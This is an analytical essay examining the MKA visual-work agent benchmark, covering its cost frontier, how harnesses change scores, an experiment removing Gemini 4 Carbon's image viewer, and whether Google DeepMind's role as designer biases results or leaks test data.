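To show which models are reasonable choices, Artificial Analysis plots score against cost and marks the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well for less money. Suppose model A scores 50% for $3, model B scores 54% for $6, and model C scores 53% for $10. A and B are on the frontier because A is the cheapest and B has the highest score. C isn't, because B scores higher and costs less.

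Fable is on the frontier because it has the highest score. Carbon comes next, followed by the four OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna), Claude Haiku 5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Like model C, Opus is off the frontier, because it scores slightly lower than Carbon and, in the technical report, costs almost twice as much.

Small differences can decide which agents are on the frontier. In the technical report, GPT-6 Astra costs 40 cents more than Carbon and scores lower, so it would be off the frontier. The leaderboard puts it on the frontier, so its cost there must be below Carbon's $6.29. Singh and colleagues also draw a frontier, but with total tokens instead of dollars. GPT-6 Astra is on that frontier because it uses the fewest tokens, although it doesn't cost the least.

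The frontier also doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores. Fable's lead over Carbon is not statistically significant, so a buyer who pays five or six times as much for Fable may get no better performance. Each point on the chart shows a model at one effort setting, which for Fable was the most expensive one. A lower setting might score a point or two less and cost less than half as much, but the launch article has no results for Fable at other settings.

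### Prices that lasted three weeks

Singh and colleagues used Carbon's standard price to calculate its average cost of $5.63 per run. When the benchmark came out, Google Cloud was selling Carbon at half price in a promotion that ran until 30 November 2026, so the same run cost about $2.82. At the prices customers paid in November, Fable cost about 12.5 times as much as Carbon, not 6.3 times. Using the standard price therefore understated the cost advantage of the researchers' own company's model.

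By the time Carbon's discount ended, both Google and OpenAI had released newer models at different prices:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until 30 November | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.15 | $15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |

Neon would cost about $4.20 per task if it used the same number of tokens as Carbon. The real saving may be smaller, because Neon can use more tokens. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that Neon at its top setting produced about 15% more output tokens than Carbon, so its cost per task was only 17% lower even though its prices were 25% lower. Starting in January 2027, Google will also charge extra for storing Neon's input, which would add about 30 cents to a run like Carbon's.

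OpenAI's price change could matter more. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra for ordinary input and output and 60% cheaper for cached input. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so cheaper cached input saves a lot of money. At the new prices, GPT-6 Astra's average MKA task would cost just under $4 if OpenAI still charges 25% extra for input that it stores. That is less than Carbon has cost since its discount ended. GPT-6.2 Astra's actual cost on MKA depends on how many turns it takes.

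Token counts and turns are therefore more useful than dollar figures to later readers. They show how a model worked, and readers can multiply the token counts by current prices.

### What a common harness controls for

Because every MKA model runs in Stirrup, a higher score can't come from a cleverer prompt or a better PDF reader. Without a common harness, reported scores for the same model can differ widely. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the scores AI companies published with their new models. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie concludes that the companies must have used different versions of the test, different harnesses or budgets, or some combination of these, and that an agent's score reflects the whole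 system, not just the model.

But the same harness isn't equally good for every model. The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules an agent has to work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports results for the model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the history when it gets long.

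| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

Both columns show results for GPT-6 Astra. With the adapter, it solved nearly everything at every setting, and at lower cost. On the games it solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with it. A harness can therefore change a model's cost as well as its score. Someone who saw only the standard results would conclude that GPT-6 Astra needs a high effort setting to play these games at all well. ARC Prize's newer table, *Results*, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%.

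ARC Prize and OpenAI had already argued about this in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction roughly tripled the score. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific features keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while a developer's own harness shows what a customer can get out of the model. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

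### How much could the harness matter in MKA?

The harness effect in MKA is probably much smaller than the gap of 36 points or more that ARC Prize found. Stirrup sends the full conversation until it fills 70% of the context window, so an agent doesn't have to rely on its own notes for most of a run. Stirrup can also pass a model's hidden reasoning back to it. Its documentation describes fields for this, such as OpenAI's response identifiers and Google's "thought signatures". Singh and colleagues don't say whether the MKA runs used these fields for every developer's models. If the runs used them for only some developers, the comparison would be less equal than it looks.

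Other features of the setup could still favor one model over another. Anthropic describes Fable as its strongest "lead agent", able to coordinate hundreds of subagents that each take on part of a job. None of MKA's four tools lets an agent delegate work, so Fable has to do the whole task in one long conversation. Splitting the work might raise its score and could also lower its cost, because resending several short histories costs less than resending one long one. Under the formula above, one run of 120 turns processes 36 million input tokens, while four separate runs of 30 turns process about 9 million in total. The real saving would be smaller, because the subagents would have to open some of the same files and report back.

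Fable's safeguards are another example. They flag many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic has a less capable Claude model answer instead. Customers who use Fable through their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. Since a refusal scores zero, leaving the fallback off could have lowered Fable's score on MKA's clinical and chemical tasks. Singh and colleagues write that only the model changes between runs, but that doesn't show whether they turned the fallback on.

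Many customers use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity rather than a neutral harness, and Artificial Analysis already tests models in those tools for its index of coding agents. In that index, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, while Fable, one step below its top setting, scored 58 at $15.47, a little over twice the cost. The jobs differ from MKA's, so this result provides little direct evidence about costs there, but it shows that Fable isn't always five or six times as expensive as Google's best models.

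Running the 200 secret tasks in each developer's own harness would show how much Stirrup lowers each model's score. Only Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis can do that, but anyone can run the ten public tasks in both Stirrup and another harness. If scores on single tasks differed as much between harnesses as they do between two leading models, ten tasks would reveal only a gap of about 15 points or more. That would still be enough to detect an effect half the size of the one in ARC-AGI-3. Comparing turns and tokens on the same runs would also show whether a model costs less to run in its developer's harness.

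## Does the test really require looking at the images?

Some of the test does require looking at the images. When Singh and colleagues took the image viewer away from Gemini 4 Carbon, its Climb-WSR fell by about six points, and it did far worse on some tasks. The same change made no difference on GDPval, OpenAI's older test of office tasks. But Carbon kept almost nine tenths of its MKA score without the viewer, and the published figures don't show how much of that came from clever code and how much from checks that didn't require looking at an image.

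### Do agents avoid looking?

Singh and colleagues describe a "text-and-code bias" in agents, a habit of turning files into text. They say it extends to pictures, which agents often process with OCR or a pixel-analysis script instead of simply opening them.

Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis don't publish how often agents leave images unopened, and it doesn't happen in the two tasks they describe in detail. When Carbon had the image viewer, it called it 23 times on one task and 68 times on the other. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open-source multimodal agents have the opposite problem and use tools such as cropping and image search even when the model could answer without them. Whether an agent looks too little or too much probably depends on how its developer trained it.

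There is better support for the idea that agents have visual ability their usual setup doesn't bring out. *VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026) let Claude Opus 5 see the ARC-AGI-3 games as images and look back at any earlier image. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 40.68 to a perfect 100. Because the setup added both sight and visual memory, the gain doesn't show how much sight alone contributed.

### Carbon with and without the viewer

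In the MKA experiment, Carbon kept its code tool, web search and all the installed software for OCR and image analysis. It could still measure pixels, but the model could not receive images as visual input. Singh and colleagues ran the same comparison on GDPval's public tasks and had the same AI judge grade the results against GDPval's published rubrics. GDPval has no climb and regression split, so only Overall WSR is available for it.

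| Effect of removing view_image | MKA | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Climb-WSR | −5.94 points (−7.39 to −4.49) | – |
| Overall WSR | −4.58 points (−5.51 to −3.65) | +0.08 points (−0.62 to +0.78) |
| Regression-WSR | −1.96 points | – |
| Turns | 1.28 times as many | 0.95 times |
| Output tokens | 1.40 times as many | 1.05 times |
| Input tokens | 1.85 times as many | 0.89 times |

On GDPval, Carbon scored about 88% with or without the viewer and did about the same amount of work. On MKA, it did more work without the viewer and scored lower. If its score with the viewer was the published 54.3%, its score without it was about 48.4%, less than two points below GPT-6 Astra's score with the viewer. The extra tokens would raise Carbon's average cost per task from $5.63 to roughly $9, if the cached share of its input stayed the same.

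The extra turns explain only part of the extra input. Each turn resends the history, so 1.28 times as many turns should produce about 1.64 times as much input, but the input was 1.85 times as large. Each turn must also have added more material, which is consistent with Carbon printing pictures as text in some of these runs.

### Two tasks without the viewer

Singh and colleagues show the detail of two tasks, one in engineering and one in construction:

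| Task | Viewer | Climb-WSR | Overall WSR | Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machined part | Yes | 76.3% | 88.7% | 21.7 | 1.36M | 64,100 |
| Machined part | No | 63.3% | 82.4% | 51.0 | 6.21M | 113,900 |
| Road photographs | Yes | 86.7% | 96.0% | 43.0 | 4.87M | 94,000 |
| Road photographs | No | 14.3% | 64.7% | 76.5 | 18.06M | 207,500 |

In the machined-part task, the agent has to decide whether a workshop can make a part with the equipment it has. The part's shape appears only in an image of a technical drawing. With the viewer, Carbon opened one crop of the drawing after another and read off the dimensions, tolerances and spacing. In all three runs it found the features that would cause trouble in the workshop.

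Without the viewer, Carbon wrote code that printed the drawing in its terminal as Braille characters. Each character is a grid of dots two wide and four high, so it can represent eight black or white pixels, and many lines of them form a coarse picture. Carbon also located edges with OpenCV, an image-analysis library, and measured the distances between them in pixels. It then read the printed dimensions with OCR to work out the scale. For example, if an edge labeled 2 inches is 400 pixels long, an unlabeled 30-pixel gap is 0.15 inches wide. Carbon used 30 of its 49 code calls for this kind of work.

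Without the viewer, Carbon scored 86.2% on Overall WSR in one of two runs, which Singh and colleagues treat as a tie with the average of 88.7% with the viewer. It scored 78.7% in the other run because it missed holes that were too close together and features that were too close to a wall. Carbon could measure those gaps, but an agent that measures one thing at a time finds a problem only if it checks the right place. A good image may show at a glance where the metal is thin.

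In the road-photograph task, the agent gets a road-inspection report with photographs, a manual for classifying road damage and a contractor's price list. It has to produce a cost estimate that includes damage visible in the photographs but missing from the written log. With the viewer, Carbon looked at the photographs and enlarged parts of them, and it found the unlisted pothole in every run.

Without the viewer, 67 of Carbon's 84 tool calls ran image-processing code. Carbon extracted the photographs, mapped cracks, printed the pictures as shaded text, and tried to match them to the figures in the manual. The pothole appeared in the shaded text as a dark cluster of characters, but Carbon didn't recognize it. In every run it concluded that the photographs showed no unlisted damage, so its workbook left out a repair and failed every check that depended on the pothole.

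Carbon still earned 64.7% of the weight on this task, although its workarounds had failed to find the pothole, so most of the rubric didn't depend on finding it. But without the viewer, Carbon lost nearly all the credit it had earned with it on the climb checks.

However, climb checks are not the same as visual checks. Based on the scores with the viewer, climb checks carry at most 30% of this task's weight, so at least nine of the 31 points that Carbon lost on Overall WSR must have come from regression checks, which the panel of earlier models reliably passed. Part of this work was apparently routine for a model that looks at the photographs.

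The road task is also an extreme case. Singh and colleagues report that removing the viewer cut Climb-WSR by 34 to 72 points on photographs and medical images, and the road task had the 72-point drop. They don't say how many tasks had drops this large, but the narrow interval around the average drop limits the number. If they calculated that interval from the 200 task-level differences, those differences had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far from an average, at most about 24 of the 200 tasks can then have lost 34 points or more.

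### Why did the score fall by only six points?

Artificial Analysis says that the visual files are required to complete the tasks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that scores drop less than one might expect when an agent can't open them. They attribute this to persistence, as Carbon recovered part of the score by writing code to get at what it couldn't see.

Carbon's extra work without the viewer supports this. It took more turns and wrote more on MKA but not on GDPval, so it was evidently missing something on MKA and trying to replace it. The better of the two runs on the machined part shows that it could do so, but on the road photographs it used 1.8 times as many turns and recovered nothing that mattered.

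Another possible explanation is that many checks don't require seeing the images. In the Nottingham solar task, most of the steps are ordinary computation. An agent that can't see the landlord's floor plans can still put the right address on the report, use the right template and add up a column of rents. If most points come from checks like these, the average score would drop only slightly even if every workaround failed.

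Carbon may also see too poorly for the viewer to help on some of the checks that need it. The experiment can only detect a loss on checks that Carbon passes with the viewer, and Carbon earns just over half the weight on the climb checks. If Carbon misreads a drawing both with and without the viewer, its score doesn't drop, even though the check depends entirely on reading the drawing. The six points therefore probably understate how much of the test depends on sight.

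Research on other tests makes this plausible. In *VIALS* (2026), Lau, Udumulla and colleagues gave ten models 161 questions about images from biology laboratories. Between 83% and 93% of each model's errors came from misreading the image, such as miscounting cells or picking the wrong label, rather than from the later arithmetic or science. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of abstract visual reasoning, attributes about 56% of failures to perception alone and 1% to reasoning alone.

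Models may also report what they expect instead of what is in the picture, a problem that Singh and colleagues mention too. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested for this with pictures of familiar animals with an extra leg, such as five-legged dogs. In an example from laboratory work, Lau and colleagues asked which features on a map of a DNA molecule were at least 600 units long. One model answered from the typical length of such a feature rather than measuring the one on the map.

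Removing the viewer may not remove sight completely, either. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave OpenAI's Astra a text file listing the color values of a small picture as numbers, without the picture's width or height. With no tools except one to read the file, Astra correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. This was an informal test with a well-known image from Wikipedia, and Carbon may not have the same skill. But a model that can make out a picture from numbers may also get some information from Braille dots, so the experiment may be comparing good sight with poor sight rather than with no sight.

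Agents also use view_image to check the layout of their own pages, so some of the lost points could be for overlapping labels in the report instead of missed details in the inputs. This effect is probably small, because GDPval also asks for finished files, and Carbon's scores there didn't drop when it couldn't look at its work. However, GDPval's rubrics may have few checks on layout.

### How to tell the explanations apart

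Google DeepMind already has much of the data needed to explain the small average drop. The experts' justifications cite the source of each right answer, so the team could sort the checks into those answered from a picture and those answered from text or a table, then report the drop for each group. If scores fell by 30 points on the picture checks and by almost nothing on the others, the small average would mostly reflect the number of checks that don't require looking at images. If scores on the picture checks also fell by only a few points, the models must have either found the answers another way or been poor at reading images to begin with.

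Separating those two would take a new set of runs with blank pictures. Code can't recover anything from a blank image, so the score would show what an agent can earn without any visual information. With real pictures and no viewer, Carbon scored about 48% on the climb checks. If it scored 20% with blank pictures, code would be recovering a great deal from the real ones, and MKA would depend heavily on its visual files. If it scored 46%, the workarounds would be adding almost nothing, and Carbon would be getting most of its points from other material.

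Some researchers include a test like this from the start. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of math problems with figures, first determined which problems can't be solved without the figure and then ran six models with and without it. Scale Labs describes a visual test whose contributors had to confirm that a model couldn't solve a task without the image. A rule for whole tasks would be too coarse for MKA's long rubrics, but the experts could have labeled each check by whether it requires the images.

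It would also help to count the checks that Carbon passes only with the viewer, since an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar count for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two small open-source agents that write code to crop or transform images. The same agent without tools, or a similar model that had never learned to use them, could also solve 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. In one example, an agent wrote code to help identify the material of a glove, but the code only displayed the original photograph again.

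That result doesn't mean view_image is equally dispensable. The agents in Guo and colleagues' study were given the picture from the start, and their tools only let them examine it more closely. An MKA agent starts with only file paths, so without view_image it never receives the picture.

### Limits of the experiment

Singh and colleagues tested only Carbon, and other models may depend on sight more or less than it does. *AgentVista* (2026), a test built on realistic photographs and other images, shows how much this can vary. Image-processing tools raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18.2% to 20.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 13.4% to 17.2%, about twice the gain. Both are older models, and the tools were again for examining images more closely. Even so, Carbon's six-point drop may not apply to every model on the leaderboard. A model that writes worse code than Carbon might lose far more,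 because it would have fewer ways to compensate.

Carbon also had internet access throughout. Singh and colleagues note that an agent may find some information online instead of in a picture. For example, a published map or a manual's text could replace an image in the folder. This would make the drop smaller than it would be offline. Repeating both conditions with web search and the container's internet connection turned off would show how much smaller.

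The comparison with GDPval also has a weakness, because the AI judge applied rubrics, whereas GDPval usually has people compare two pieces of work without knowing who made them. A person comparing two slide decks might prefer the one whose author had checked the layout, even if the rubric doesn't cover layout. So the result shows that Carbon can satisfy GDPval's rubrics without looking, but clients might still notice a difference.

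The contrast between the two tests is probably real, and it supports the designers' main criticism of GDPval. GDPval's rubrics may be easier, since Carbon passes 88% of their weight and only 72% of MKA's, and easy checks might be less sensitive to losing the viewer. But Carbon passes about 96% of the weight of MKA's regression checks, and its score on those still fell by two points without the viewer.

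### What happens when agents do look

The VIALS results suggest that code and sight work best together. Lau and colleagues tested the same models in two ways. First, the models answered after seeing the image once, without tools. Then they worked as agents that could crop, enlarge and measure the image with code before they answered. These are some of the results in one harness, OpenCode:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tokens used with tools |
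|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times as many |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times as many |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times as many |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times as many |

Most models improved greatly but used many more tokens. An agent that writes code when it encounters a picture may therefore be enlarging it enough to read, as Carbon did with the drawing of the machined part, rather than avoiding it. Singh and colleagues' complaint is fair only when code replaces looking at the image.

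Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in OpenAI's own Codex, almost nine points more than in OpenCode. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) breaks down a similar effect for two smaller models. Basic access to tools raised their average scores by about four points. Clearer tool interfaces and results added more than three points, and letting the models return to earlier images added another three to four and a half.

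Artificial Analysis' version of the test, VIALS-AA, uses Stirrup to test newer models on the same 161 questions. Its November 2026 results show that agents can reach the same answer even when some examine the images much more than others. In the main example, the agent has to find spot 22 in an image of a gel, which laboratories use to separate proteins by weight, and read the protein's weight from a scale at the side. The right answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons.

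GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it fourfold, looked again and gave the right answer in six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It cropped the area around the spot, measured the marks on the scale, drew reference lines and calculated a weight of about 48.7, also in the right range. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 images over 27 turns, used grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured from the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot the arrow pointed to.

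Grok's mistake resembles Carbon's weaker run on the machined part, where careful measurement didn't help because the agent hadn't noticed what to measure. Looking more doesn't reliably improve results across the whole test either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59% on VIALS-AA, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. So the number of times an agent opens a picture in MKA is a poor measure of how well it sees.

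VIALS-AA also covers models without native vision, which have to interpret the images through code, much as Carbon did without its viewer. These models also differ from the others in size, training and general ability, so a gap in scores can't be attributed to vision alone. Singh and colleagues' test isolates the effect of viewing the images better because it takes one tool away from one model. Repeating it with Fable, Opus and GPT-6 Astra would show whether the drop was small because of MKA's tasks or because Carbon is good at working without the viewer.

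## Does it matter that a competitor designed the test?

Google DeepMind's role matters mostly for small differences, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 1.3-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that designs a test could gain that much through its choice of tasks, without cheating or even noticing. The published results don't suggest that Google tilted MKA toward its own models, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the 200 tasks.

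### What Google chose

Google DeepMind decided the test would be about visual work. It picked the sectors, set the rules for the rubrics, made Climb-WSR the headline score, put two Gemini models on the panel that defines that score, and chose the rivals for its report. Carbon itself helped design the test.

Ordinary decisions about which tasks to keep can bias a test. Suppose the team tried out draft tasks on Gemini, the model it could most easily use. If Gemini produced nonsense on a task, the team might conclude that the task was badly written and drop it, and the final set would favor work that Gemini does well. But a team that wants a hard test might instead keep the tasks that its own model fails. Singh and colleagues describe how a second expert reviewed each task, but they don't say whether any model's results influenced which tasks they kept.

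Each sector counts for a tenth of the score, so replacing a sector where Carbon trails a rival by six points with one where it leads by six would move the average gap by 1.2 points in Carbon's favor. That is nearly all of Carbon's lead over Opus, and two such swaps would have put Carbon ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

The decision to test visual work at all may also have helped Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported on 6 November that Carbon came first on VIALS-AA, the test on scientific images, with a score of 64%, and led in three of its eight fields. Fable wasn't in the comparison because Anthropic released it three days later. Handshake AI designed VIALS-AA, so Carbon's good performance on visual work isn't limited to tasks that Google wrote. But the result also means that Google built its benchmark in an area where it could expect to do well.

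Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra by four points on MKA but by only about one point on VIALS-AA, or two tasks out of 161. A home advantage on MKA would produce this difference, but so could chance or the fact that the two tests score very different work.

The choice of headline score is to Google's credit. Its own model, Carbon, trails Fable by 2.2 points on the headline score, Climb-WSR, but by only 1.4 on Overall WSR.

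### How Google presented the result

Doshi and Caine wrote in their blog post that Carbon was "#2 in quality among the models we tested" and cost a sixth as much per task as the top model, according to Rijo, who also noticed that the post didn't name the top model. The technical report linked in the post names Fable in its abstract, and Artificial Analysis named Fable as the leader the same day. So Google didn't hide the result, but someone who read only the blog post wouldn't learn that Anthropic had won.

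The claim to second place also needs caution, because Carbon's lead over Opus isn't statistically significant. Singh and colleagues' statements about these gaps are each defensible, but their wording consistently favors Carbon. In the discussion of costs, they describe Fable's 2.2-point lead over Carbon as "statistically non-significant", but in the next item they give Opus's 1.3-point deficit without that label. In the conclusion, they describe Carbon as "matching top deliverable quality" at a much lower cost.

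The choice of rivals affects the cost comparison more than the quality ranking. Carbon is the cheapest of the four models in Google's report, but on the wider leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than a fifth as much and scores at most about seven points lower. OpenAI could therefore advertise Sol against Carbon much as Google advertises Carbon against Fable, though with a larger loss in quality. Google had a fair reason to leave Sol out, because Sol was on the panel and the report compares only models that weren't. That reason doesn't apply to Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, which are also on the leaderboard's cost frontier and cost less than Carbon.

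The report also has a table that compares MKA with other benchmarks on five features, such as whether the test truly depends on vision and whether the grader both looks at files and runs code on them. MKA is the only one with a "yes" for all five. Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table like this, and the authors choose the columns.

Public criticism of MKA has been mild so far. Rijo, whose site PPC Land covers digital marketing, pointed out that one of the ranked vendors designed the test and that an OpenAI model graded it. He asked whether buyers should rely on a vendor's test, but didn't claim that the results were wrong.

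### What the safeguards cover

Artificial Analysis runs every model on the leaderboard in its own harness. This stops Google from giving Carbon better instructions, or from running it several times and reporting the best attempt. But it can't correct a biased choice of tasks. The protection is weaker for the scores in the technical report, since it isn't clear who ran those models.

The terms of the partnership are not public. Neither Artificial Analysis' launch article nor the technical report says whether Google paid for the runs, saw the results before publication, or could have stopped their release. The founders' general promise that nobody can pay for a better result doesn't cover these points. Payment for the runs would be unremarkable, but readers should know about it. A right to veto publication would be more serious, because Google could then block results it disliked even if the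 test was run honestly.

Using an OpenAI model as the judge removes the risk that a Gemini judge would favor Gemini's work, but it doesn't remove bias in the rubrics. If a rubric gives points for a layout that Gemini produces by default, a neutral judge will still award Gemini those points. For AA-Briefcase, its own test of office work, Artificial Analysis splits the judging among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias toward any one family. It could do the same here, but that wouldn't change the rubrics.

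Anyone can inspect the ten public tasks and their rubrics, but ten is a small sample. Even if all ten were flawless and Google had picked them at random, up to about a quarter of the secret tasks could still have serious flaws, at the 95% confidence level. Google probably didn't pick them at random, since teams tend to publish examples they are proud of.

Fable's first place doesn't rule out a small advantage for Carbon, although it looks like the most persuasive safeguard because a company that rigged a test would hardly let a rival win. If the design had given Carbon an extra 1.5 points, Carbon's fair score would be 52.8%, just below Opus, and Fable would lead either way. Fable's win is also weaker evidence because Anthropic released Fable the day before the launch, so Google almost certainly designed the tasks without knowing how Fable would do on them. Without Fable, Carbon would have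 been first in Google's report. Google still deserves credit for including a new rival that beat its own model.

### Who has seen the secret tasks?

A benchmark loses its value if models learn the answers in training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. A later study found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Keeping the tasks off the internet prevents the most common kind of leak, in which a developer accidentally includes the test among the web pages collected for training.

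But "private" doesn't mean that only Artificial Analysis has the tasks. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, point out that testing a model through its developer's own service shows the developer the test questions in plain text. The table applies this to MKA, assuming that Artificial Analysis reaches each commercial model that way:

| Who | Prompts and files | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
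| Google DeepMind | All | All |
| Artificial Analysis | All | All |
| OpenAI | All prompts, and the files its models open | All, through the judge |
| Anthropic | All prompts, and the files its models open | None |
| The public | Ten other tasks | Ten other tasks |

OpenAI gets the rubrics, which state the right answers, because the judge uses them to grade answers. The material for all 200 tasks therefore passes through OpenAI's systems every time Artificial Analysis tests any company's model. Anthropic, whose model leads, sees less of the test than either of its two main competitors.

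This doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI reads or keeps the material. Developers often promise business customers not to train on their data, and some agree not to store it at all. Trask and colleagues object that such promises require trust and can be broken by accident.

Google's position is different because it holds the whole benchmark permanently. Singh and colleagues write that they separated the secret tasks from the public ones to prevent contamination, but they don't say who inside Google can open the secret set or whether the Gemini teams keep it out of training. Google could easily make a short public commitment on both points, though outsiders would still have to take its word.

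Even if Google promised not to train on the 200 tasks, it would have a subtler advantage. It knows which occupations the test covers, what the files look like and how the experts write their checks. It could hire other architects and radiologists to write thousands of similar tasks and train Gemini on those. This would leak no secret answers and might make Gemini better at office work, but Gemini's score would still rise more than its general ability because the training tasks would resemble the test. Rivals can now do some of this with the ten public tasks, but Google has had a head start. There is no evidence that Google did this for Carbon, but the concern will grow with later Gemini models, which Google can train after seeing the finished benchmark.

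### The price of secrecy

Secrecy also prevents criticism. Singh and colleagues needed the 220 GDPval tasks and rubrics that OpenAI had published to show that Carbon does just as well on those tasks without its image viewer. Nobody outside Google and Artificial Analysis can run that experiment on MKA's 200 tasks or check their rubrics for wrong answers.

Publishing a test's tasks makes it easy to check, but its ranking becomes less trustworthy with every new model that may have trained on them. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped its version of GDPval from its main index, in a revision that for the first time based most of the index on private material. Secret tasks keep a test useful for longer, but readers have to trust the test's owner, and MKA's owner, Google DeepMind, has its own models in the ranking.

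Google could avoid some of this trade-off by publishing 20 of the 200 tasks every year and replacing them with new ones. Outsiders could then check whether the tasks behind earlier scores were sound, while most of the test stayed secret. Google could also let an outside auditor read all 200 tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

### Three earlier cases

OpenAI was in Google's position when it released GDPval in September 2025, having designed a test that a rival won. Human experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of the comparisons, against about 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's announcement named Claude as the best model and explained that Claude was especially strong on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. That was more open than Google's blog post, although the explanation also made GPT-5 look good.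 OpenAI also published part of the test, which later allowed Google to find a weakness in it.

OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark became public late. Epoch AI, a research group, presented this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and admitted that it should have been more open.

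When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The released model, the computing budget and the set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test, so the score doesn't prove cheating. But the late disclosure made it harder for OpenAI to get the benefit of the doubt. Google has avoided this mistake by putting its name on MKA, and the report lists only Google employees as authors. Google does have more control than OpenAI in one respect, because no MKA tasks are hidden from it, while Epoch planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

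The third case involved private testing. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI developer Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can publish the best score and withhold the rest. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the study and said their policy on testing unreleased models was public. Cohere competes with the companies it criticized, so the critics had a conflict of interest too.

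Google could do the same on MKA without asking anyone, because it has the tasks, the rubrics and the open-source harness. The gain would be modest but not trivial. Assume that luck moves a model's score on a single task by about ten points from run to run. Its average over 200 tasks then varies by about

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

The best of 27 equally good versions would typically score two such steps above the average, or about 1.4 points, which is slightly more than Carbon's lead over Opus. If the versions also differed in which tasks they were good at, picking the best scorer would raise the score further. A fresh run by Artificial Analysis would remove the part of the gain that is due to luck, but the chosen version would still be the one that best suited these 200 tasks. No source reports that Google selected Carbon this way, and a developer has many other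 reasons for choosing which version to release.

### Could technology replace trust?

Google has been working on part of this problem. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a method that hides the test from the model's owner and the model from the tester. Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

1. One side rents a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it.
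2. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. Both sides compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model, and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the scores. Then it shuts down.

In the pilot, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered secret safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask and colleagues say an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Users still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together to break the encryption.

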